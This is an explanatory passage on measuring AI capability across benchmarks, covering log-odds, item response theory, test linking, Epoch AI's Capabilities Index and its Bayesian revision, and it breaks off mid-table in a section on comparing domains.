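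log-odds = ln( (successes + 0.5) / (failures + 0.5) )

Under this rule, a perfect score is worth 4.4 on a test of 41 questions and 7.6 on a test of 1,000. This makes some sense as a measure of evidence, since 1,000 right answers in a row are more convincing than 41. But a model with perfect scores on both tests would appear 3.2 units better in the domain with the longer test.

One problem can also substantially change the log-odds of a near-perfect score on a short test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Two of those are public, and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the other 41. If it had missed two problems instead of one, its gap between mathematics and business workflows would be about 3.3 log-odds instead of 4.1. Its predecessor's gap was 3.1, so one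 problem may account for much of the apparent growth in unevenness.

### Tests that are not equally hard

Even with the right curve, the right corrections and no perfect scores, the transform doesn't make two benchmarks equally hard.

Converting scores to log-odds does not show whether a low score comes from a harder test or weaker skill. For example, ProactBench tests 16 models in three stages, called emergent, critical and recovery. The models' average log-odds are 0.13, −0.53 and −2.22, which correspond to pass rates of about 53%, 37% and 10%. The recovery stage could be harder, or the models could be worse at the skill it tests.

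If the recovery stage were just a harder version of the critical stage, with the same slope, every model's log-odds would drop by about the same amount from one stage to the next. Instead, the drops had a standard deviation of 0.76 across models. *ProactBench* treats this as evidence that recovery is not merely a harder test of the same skill, though chance and differences in slope could explain some of the variation. Some models have larger drops than others, but determining whether a given model is worse at recovery than at the critical stage would require a separate estimate of each stage's difficulty.

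## How does item response theory separate ability from difficulty?

Educational testers faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. Marks can't fairly rank students who took different tests, because 60% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 75% on an easy one. Classical test theory, the older approach, adds up the right answers, so a student's result depends on which test they took. Item response theory works with individual questions, called items, and estimates each question's difficulty together with each student's ability.

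Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, traces the theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh. He credits Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service in the US with driving its later development. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, says that many large-scale testing programmes now use the theory to build and score their tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues that it would also allow direct comparison of AI systems that answered different sets of reasoning questions.

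### Three ways to describe a question

The theory applies the logistic curve to a single question, so the curve gives the chance of a right answer instead of a score. Its three standard versions differ in how many numbers, or parameters, describe each question. Writing d for ability minus difficulty:

- One parameter: chance = 1 / (1 + e^−d)
- Two parameters: chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × d))
- Three parameters: chance = floor + (1 − floor) × (two-parameter chance)

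Difficulty is still the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the curve's floor and its top. Testers also call the slope the question's discrimination, because it shows how sharply the question separates test-takers just below that ability from those just above it. The floor allows for guessing. To find faulty questions, Land and Bikel used a curve with a ceiling as a fourth parameter.

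The table shows the chance of a right answer on a question with a difficulty of 0.

| Ability | Difficulty only | Slope of 2 | Slope of 2 and floor of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

These numbers describe how a question behaves. As Baker points out, they don't show whether it tests the intended skill.

The choice of version can change a model's estimated ability. The one-parameter version gives the same ability to all models that get the same number of questions right on the same test. The two-parameter version also takes into account which questions they got right. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, with slopes of 2 and 0.5. Model A gets only the steep question right and model B only the shallow one, so both score 50%. The one-parameter version gives both an ability of 0, but the two-parameter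 version puts A at 0.86 and B at −0.86, because the steep question is much stronger evidence of ability. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations should measure, warns that readers can misinterpret ability estimates if they assume that equal accuracy means equal ability.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

At the start, both the abilities and the difficulties are unknown. Alan Birnbaum proposed a way round this in 1968, which alternates between the two:

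1. Give every test-taker a rough ability, such as the log-odds of their raw score.
2. Treat those abilities as correct and find the difficulty of each question that makes the actual answers most likely.
3. Treat those difficulties as correct and estimate every ability again in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

Suppose four models have rough abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two of them answer a question correctly. In the one-parameter version, the best estimate of the question's difficulty is the value at which the four chances of a correct answer given by the curve add up to 2. That value is 0.5, where the chances are 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%. If three models had answered correctly, the estimate would be −0.9. Step 3 uses the same kind of sum, but across one model's questions.

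Baker works through a test of ten questions taken by 16 students. The questions' difficulties range from −2.37 to 2.06. Students with four right answers have an ability of −0.42, and those with nine have 2.33. One student got all ten right and had to be left out because no finite ability best fits a perfect score. A score of 100% has no log-odds for the same reason.

The procedure also needs a fixed zero point, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. In the two-parameter version the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Baker's program sets the average difficulty to 0. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, instead scale abilities so that a reference group of models has a mean of 0 and a standard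 deviation of 1. They do this separately for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and note that abilities in different subjects are therefore not directly comparable.

### Linking tests through shared test-takers

Item response theory can place two different tests on one scale if some test-takers took both. In this invented example, all questions within a benchmark are equally hard and have a slope of 1.

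| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | Not tested | 50% |

Setting the difficulty of benchmark A to 0 gives X an ability of 1 and Y an ability of 2. Y's score of 27% on benchmark B is −1 in log-odds, so B's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Z scored 50% on B, so its ability equals B's difficulty, 3. Z is therefore two units more able than X, despite its lower score. The curve also predicts that X would score 12% on B and that Z would score 95% on A.

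Without Y's results on both benchmarks, the scores could not show how much harder B is than A. If B's difficulty were also 0, Z's ability would be 0 and X would be the stronger model. The link assumes that Y has the same ability on both benchmarks. If A tested mathematics and B tested coding, part of Y's drop could come from weaker coding, but this calculation would still treat the whole drop as extra difficulty. Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in a similar way for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

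Baker links real tests through the same 16 students, who took an original test as well as an easy and a hard test of ten questions each. Because each test's average difficulty was set to 0, the group's average ability came out as 0.06 on the original test, 0.44 on the easy one and −0.11 on the hard one. Baker attributes these differences to the tests, since the students were the same. Subtracting 0.38 from every ability and difficulty on the easy test, and adding 0.17 to those on the hard test, puts them on the original test's scale.

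After the adjustment, individual results still varied widely. One student's estimated ability was −0.42 on the original test, 0.64 on the easy one and −1.64 on the hard one. Baker attributes this to chance, since the tests were short and the group was small. A link between two AI benchmarks that relies on only a few shared models can be similarly unreliable.

Linking matters most when many results are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that simple averages mislead when models answer different questions of unequal difficulty, and that item response theory recovers the correct results. Its tests outside language tasks use data simulated from the two-parameter curve, and the paper acknowledges that this favours methods that model difficulty.

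### How much information a question carries

A question says most about a test-taker's ability when the outcome is hard to predict. For the two-parameter curve, the information in one answer is:

information = slope² × p(1 − p)

Information is the square of the curve's steepness divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The steepness, slope × p(1 − p), is how much the chance of a right answer, p, changes with ability. The variance, p(1 − p), is the random noise in the answer.

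The product p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, about a fifth as much. The information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table assumes a slope of 1 and a test of 100 questions whose difficulties are already known.

| Chance of success | Information per question | Share of maximum | Standard error of ability |
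|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 75% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 19% | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 1.01 |

It would take about 526 questions that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly to estimate its ability as precisely as 100 questions that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When comparing two domains, the less precise ability estimate limits the precision of the comparison. If a model scores 50% on 100 coding questions and 99% on 100 mathematics questions, almost all the uncertainty in the gap comes from mathematics.

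Doubling a question's slope quadruples its information, while guessing reduces it. With a slope of 1, a 25% guessing floor lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15 when the question's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. When ability is two units below the difficulty, the floor removes about three-quarters of the information.

Testers use the formula to choose questions. An adaptive test estimates ability after each answer and then picks the question that gives the most information at that ability. A strong model therefore usually skips the easy questions.

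### Why AI models are unusual test-takers

An exam board may have many thousands of students answering a few dozen questions, while AI researchers often have a few dozen or a few hundred models answering thousands of questions. A long test gives precise estimates of each model's ability, but the precision of each question's estimated difficulty and slope depends on how many models answered it. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the question estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add another test-taker.

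Estimating difficulty from the text of the questions cannot replace testing more models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used a language-encoding model to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions from their text and answer options, but it explained only about 13% of the variation in difficulty.

Many of the models are also closely related. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models on 13,232 MMLU questions. About 2% of the models came from major developers' official accounts, and the rest were community variants, mostly of a small set of base models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of base family and size.

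It is unclear how much this overlap matters. Paquin and Jain consider it harmless for estimating question difficulty. When they split their models into two random halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992. But both halves probably contained variants of the same base models, so this is weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for an unrelated family. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their standard errors assume independent models, an assumption that related models can break.

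Many standard methods assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but Xie and colleagues point out that the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered. They therefore estimate each model's ability without assuming any distribution, though their method's guarantees require large numbers of both models and questions. Paquin and Jain still start from a bell curve and average over the possible abilities, because estimating a separate ability for each model can leave the question estimates biased no matter how many models are included.

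AI benchmarks also contain more faulty questions than most exams. Exam boards usually try out their questions and remove the bad ones (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026, *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*), while AI benchmarks may have thousands of questions that nobody has checked this way. Strong models tend to match a wrong answer key less often than weak models do, but most fits don't allow negative slopes, so a question with a wrong key will usually get a slope near zero and contribute almost nothing to the ability estimates.

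### Getting more from each model's answers

Takayama and Shimizu try to make up for the shortage of models by using more information than whether each answer is right. Some evaluations of multiple-choice questions also record the probability a model gives to the correct option. This can distinguish two models that both choose correctly, such as one that gives the correct option 95% and another that gives it 40%. Their method fits one two-parameter curve to both the right-or-wrong results and the probabilities.

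In simulations with 100 questions and an initial 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. This result depends on the assumption that the probabilities are less noisy than the answers. Some companies don't release the probabilities, and models that reason before answering may not have usable ones.

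They then applied the method to MMLU, combining records from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. Of the 6,544 model entries, 6,465 appeared only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only on HELM and 22 on both. Because the leaderboards used the same questions, those 22 models served mainly to check whether the two kinds of record agree.

The right-or-wrong answers on HELM generally gave the 22 models higher abilities than the probabilities on the other leaderboard did. One likely reason is that a model giving the correct option a 60% probability on every question has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu counted each model's most probable option as its answer, the results came much closer to HELM's. A model that appears only on HELM may therefore look stronger than an equally able one on the other leaderboard.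 Comparing models that appear on both leaderboards reveals this shift, but putting all the records on one scale doesn't remove it.

### Guessing and the MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter curve to about 14 million answers, from 1,000 models on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. They wanted to know whether MMLU's single score hides a difference between the science and mathematics questions and the other questions, which make up about 78% of the test.

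Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 92% were also in the top 50 outside science and mathematics, but only 78% were in the top 50 within them. Science and mathematics have only 3,153 questions, and a ranking based on fewer questions is noisier. When the researchers ranked the models on the same number of randomly chosen questions, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out, compared with 22% for science and mathematics. The remaining difference could be due to chance. When the researchers fitted separate abilities for the two groups of questions, the correlation between those abilities was 0.965.

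The audit also shows how a guessing floor can produce a false result. Paquin and Jain measured how quickly each model's log-odds of success fell as the science and mathematics questions required more steps of reasoning. The log-odds fell faster for more able models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the rate of change. Taken at face value, this suggests that more able models are more sensitive to long reasoning.

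Weak models, however, are already close to the 25% guessing floor and can't fall much further. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated answers with a guessing floor but no difference in sensitivity. The correlation was −0.90, stronger than in the real data. When they added the floor to the fitted curve, more capable models were still more sensitive, but only slightly.

### Do a question's difficulty and slope carry over?

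Linking works only if a question behaves the same way for every group of test-takers. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* lists this property, called invariance, as one of the theory's assumptions. If it holds, researchers can estimate a question's parameters from any group that has answered it.

In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU estimates, the average slope was 1.93 for high school government and politics but only 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a slope of zero. Information depends on the square of the slope, so a question with a slope of 1.93 provides up to about 150 times as much information as one with a slope of 0.16. The researchers describe these slopes as a relationship between the questions and the models in their sample. Mathematics was hard for those models, and a stronger group might produce quite different slopes.

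*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested invariance with translated questions. The researchers gave 102 models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models a selection of MMLU questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers fitted all three versions of the curve separately in each language, then checked whether the questions came out in the same order. In the table, 1 means that every language gives the same order.

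| Parameter (three-parameter version) | School mathematics | MMLU, range across six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing floor | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Slope | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

Difficulty carried over fairly well, but slopes hardly did. Seven unrelated rankings would average about 0.14, so the lowest MMLU figure for slope is close to chance. Noise from the small number of models probably isn't the main reason slopes carried over so poorly, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language.

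Even question difficulty changed between languages. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift was 1.1 units in mathematics and 1.5 on MMLU. Swahili had the most shifted questions on MMLU, at 69%. Translated questions have nearly the same content, so parameters may carry over even less well between settings that differ more.

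The more complex curves also did worse at selecting questions. The researchers used each version to select the most informative half of the questions, then checked whether those questions ranked new models in the same order as the full set. On MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 with the one-parameter version, 0.83 with two parameters, 0.69 with three and about 0.7 with random selection. With only about 100 models, the extra parameters seem to have added more error than useful detail.

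### Predicting scores on tasks a model has not seen

A practical way to test the theory is to see how well it predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built a dataset called WILD for this purpose. It has the answers of 65 models to each of 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The main analysis leaves out models designed to reason at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to them.

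The researchers estimated the question parameters from 55 models and treated the other 10 as new. They gave the method a few of a new model's answers on some tasks, then used it to predict the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models. The average error was under 7 percentage points after 16 well-chosen questions and under 6 after 128. Taking into account how much text each question required a model to process cut the total needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

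A version with several abilities per model gave the best results. But when the researchers chose all the questions in advance, the ordinary two-parameter curve did about as well with up to 32 questions. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each task did better than either.

The 112 tasks were new to the 10 test models, but the other 55 models had already answered them. The tasks' difficulties were therefore known, just as model Y's scores revealed the difficulty of benchmark B. The study supports linking through shared test-takers, but it doesn't show that the method could predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken.

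A 7-point error also matters more near the ceiling. The gap between 90% and 97% is about 1.3 log-odds, while a 7-point gap at 50% is about 0.3.

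## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put many benchmarks on one scale?

Item response theory uses models' answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is available, so Ho and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and keeps adding new results. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' paper, and two of its researchers were co-authors.

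The equation is the two-parameter curve with a benchmark in place of a question:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. Each model has one ability for all domains, which Epoch AI calls its capability. Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single domains such as mathematics.

A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability raises the chance of success on nearly all of them, so the curve is steep. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly with ability.

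### Equal ability, different scores

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the first version of the visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The calculation for a model with an ECI of 150 is:

- WeirdML: 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%
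- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%

The model has only one ability and the benchmarks are equally hard, so the 13-point gap between the scores comes entirely from the benchmarks' different slopes. Epoch AI calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The next table extends the example to weaker and stronger models. The rows for 140 and 150 are Epoch AI's figures, and the others use the rounded slopes.

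| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI minus WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% | −19 points |
| 140 | 39% | 25% | −14 points |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | +13 points |
| 157 | 72% | 92% | +20 points |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% | +9 points |

The lead passes from WeirdML to ARC-AGI and then narrows, although every row has a single ability.

Log-odds alone don't fix this. A model with an ECI of 174 has expected scores of 2.3 in log-odds on WeirdML and 6.0 on ARC-AGI, even though its ability is the same in both cases. Dividing each figure by its benchmark's slope gives 28.6 both times, which is how far the model's ECI is above the two benchmarks' shared difficulty of 145.4.

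According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169. The curve gives a model at 169 an expected score of 99.3% on ARC-AGI, but OpenAI reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which fits a model at about 165. On this part of the curve, a difference of less than one percentage point corresponds to nearly four ECI points.

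### How the 2025 version fitted the curves

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have held. The method can work despite the gaps because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, which links the benchmarks as model Y linked benchmarks A and B. To keep the links strong, the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

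Epoch AI ran a handful of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with the same set-up for every model. It collected scores for the rest from developers and public leaderboards, where instructions, tools and the amount of computing power can differ. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different set-ups, the researchers kept the highest.

They then used least squares to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. They fixed two numbers to set the scale's zero and unit, which left 253 to estimate, or about one for every five scores.

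To fix the zero and the unit, the paper gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then came out at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Since few people have any feel for such numbers, the public index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model's ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's) / (GPT-5's ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's)

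For GPT-4 this gives 130 + 20 × (−0.21 / 0.84), or 125. Epoch AI's own 2025 data, based on a slightly different set of scores, put the model at 125.7. Stretching the scale by a factor of about 24 also divides every slope by the same factor, so the expected scores don't change. The two anchor models are a convenient choice, and Epoch AI may change them later, according to its *FAQ*.

The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, but the abilities of the best models still rose along a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks, although a quite different collection might give a different rate.

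They also checked whether the benchmarks that leading developers choose to report inflate the results, by fitting abilities separately on those benchmarks and on the rest. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Least squares finds the one set of values that best fits the scores, while a Bayesian fit starts from a wide range of possible values and weighs each combination by how well it explains the scores. This gives every AI model a range of plausible abilities. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as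 the AI model's ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

This makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The published scores barely changed, moving by about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

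The new version also treats errors differently. Least squares counts a five-point miss the same at 50% as at 98%. The Bayesian version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Its spread shrinks near both ends:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Each benchmark has its own noise, defined as the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI initially assumes that this noise is typically around 10 points, an estimate the data can then change. A benchmark with 10 points of noise has a standard deviation of 6 points when the expected score is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%.

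Chance alone would produce 10 points of noise on a 25-question test, but most benchmarks are much longer. On a 500-question test, chance accounts for about 2 points, so most of the 10 would have to come from something else. Some of it comes from differences in test set-up, and some from models being better at some benchmarks than their overall ability implies and worse at others. The index therefore treats much of a model's unevenness across benchmarks as noise around a single ability score.

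Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fall between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The paper had also required at least four scores, but they could take any value. The new rule is stricter because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond would not count towards the four.

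The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9% and a zero as 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results. For example, if the noise on ARC-AGI is 10 points, the expected score that best explains a recorded 99.9% is 98.8%, which fits a model with an ECI of about 167. If Epoch AI recorded perfect scores as 99.99%, the best-fitting ECI would be about 169. With either cut-off, a perfect score on ARC-AGI would slightly lower the estimate for a model with an ECI of 174, even though no model can score higher. The model's other scores limit the effect.

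The anchors have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 in every plausible combination. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the distance between the anchors, so any error in the estimated distance between the anchors more than doubles at the top of the scale.

A model's ECI can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and every new score can shift the benchmark difficulties. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144 in Epoch AI's 2025 data and 147 in the data behind Epoch AI's later estimate of the trend among leading models. The earlier value is just below the later interval of 145 to 149.

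### How well one number predicts scores

The curve predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the benchmark's average every time. The average R² was 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40.

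They also hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. With all benchmarks pooled, R² was 0.86 and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The higher R² is partly due to pooling, because much of the variation is between easy and hard benchmarks, and a method could predict that part without any information about the models.

The same test compared the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The straight line did as well, with an R² of 0.87, so the scores don't show which shape is right.

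With an error of 10 points, a model's skill can still be quite uneven across domains. The table pairs models from Epoch AI's 2025 data with almost the same ECI.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (most thinking) | 139.2 | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano (medium effort) | 139.2 | 74% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with thinking) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
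| o3-mini (high effort) | 140.5 | 77% | 11% |

In both pairs, OpenAI's model did better on both mathematics benchmarks, so Anthropic's must have done better on other benchmarks, probably including coding, to reach the same ECI. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photo was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind has optimised its models more for images.

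Predicting something outside the index is a harder test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks each one can complete, known as its time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both figures, then checked it on the other 40%. R² was 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

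Each extra unit of ability on the paper's scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40, and a gain of 0.19 units doubles it.

This was higher than the 0.75 for GPQA Diamond's log-odds. FrontierMath's log-odds were higher still, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both figures, and a high value is easy to get with so few. The result also dates from 2025, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating time horizons from ECI scores greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks AI can do, citing OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI.

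In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

### What it costs to use whole benchmarks

The fit uses only one score per benchmark, so the result depends on how testers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves has much the same effect as doubling its weight, even though the questions and answers haven't changed.

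Suppose a model scores 73% on a mathematics benchmark and 27% on a coding benchmark, and both benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Least squares gives the model an expected score of 50%, and so an ability of 0. If we split the coding benchmark into two halves with the same difficulty and slope, and the model scores 27% on each, its expected score becomes the average of 73%, 27% and 27%, which is 42%, and its ability falls to −0.31.

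Several benchmarks that test nearly the same skill have the same effect as one benchmark split several ways, so a domain with many benchmarks influences the index more than a domain with few. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that is strong in a less tested domain will therefore tend to get a lower ECI than its skills there would suggest. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may have a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain.

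Fitting every question separately would remove the effect of splitting, but it would give more weight to benchmarks with more questions. MMLU's 14,042 questions could easily outweigh the 43 in FrontierMath Tier 4. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because that let them include many more, and they suggest using question-level results in future.

### Averaging raw scores instead

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. It lists nine tests in version 5.0, including AutomationBench-AA for business workflows, CritPt for physics, Terminal-Bench-Science for scientific work and AA-Omniscience for factual knowledge.

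An average has some advantages over the ECI. Anyone with the scores and weights can recalculate it, and a model's result doesn't change when other models take the tests. The weights are also an explicit judgement about which skills matter, whereas a benchmark's influence on the ECI depends on its difficulty, slope and noise, none of which reflects how useful the skill is.

An average of benchmark scores is fair only if every model takes every test, and it needs results on a common scale. Artificial Analysis reports AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, as an Elo rating, which is based on comparing models with each other and has no upper limit. To average such ratings with percentages, someone must first choose a rule for converting them into points. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-rated benchmarks because its curve needs scores between 0 and 1.

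Saturated tests affect the two kinds of index very differently. In this invented example, every test has a slope of 1, model P has an ability of 3 and model Q has an ability of 5.

| Test | Difficulty | Model P | Model Q | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| Medium | 0 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.1 |
| Hard | 4 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| Average | | 73.5% | 90.7% | 17.3 |

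The easy and medium tests make up two-thirds of the average, but P and Q score almost the same on them, so the 46-point gap on the hard test shrinks to 17 points in the average. If the index drops the easy and medium tests, P's score falls from 73.5 to 26.9 and Q's from 90.7 to 73.1, although neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis's top score fell in the same way when it replaced older tests in January 2026.

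A least-squares fit of the logistic curve gives P an ability of 3 and Q an ability of 5 with or without the two easier tests, as long as enough other models have taken the hard test to establish its difficulty. Often too few models have taken a new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

The methods also differ in how much they react to errors on a saturated test. Suppose some questions on the easy test have wrong answer keys, and Q scores 94% on it instead of 99.8%. Q's average score would drop by 1.9 points, about a ninth of the gap between the models. An average of log-odds would drop by 1.1, more than half of the two-unit gap. The least-squares estimate of Q's ability would fall by only 0.004, because the curve is almost flat there, so even a large change in ability would hardly alter the expected score. The Bayesian version reacts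 more than least squares, since it allows less noise near 100%.

A test that the best models have saturated can still be useful for weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions keeping old benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU so that the scale covers earlier models. In the 2025 data, Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K and had an ECI of 98, while Llama 2-70B scored 70% and had an ECI of 117.

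## Can a latent scale say that a model is better at maths than at coding?

The general Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one ability, so it can't show that a model is stronger in one domain than in another. Researchers can instead estimate a separate ability for each domain, using only that domain's benchmarks. A model might then have an ability of 2 in mathematics and 1 in coding. The difference isn't a reliable measure of unevenness, because it depends on how the researchers lined up the two scales, and benchmark scores alone don't determine how to do that.

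### Two scales, two zeros

As on a single test, adding a constant k to every coding ability and every coding difficulty changes no expected score:

slope × ((ability + k) − (difficulty + k)) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Two domains have two zeros, and fixing the zero for mathematics puts no limit on where to put the zero for coding.

Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 1 in coding, while model B has an ability of 3 in both. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to every coding ability and difficulty.

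| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Mathematics minus coding | Coding after adding 5 | Mathematics minus coding after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | −4 |
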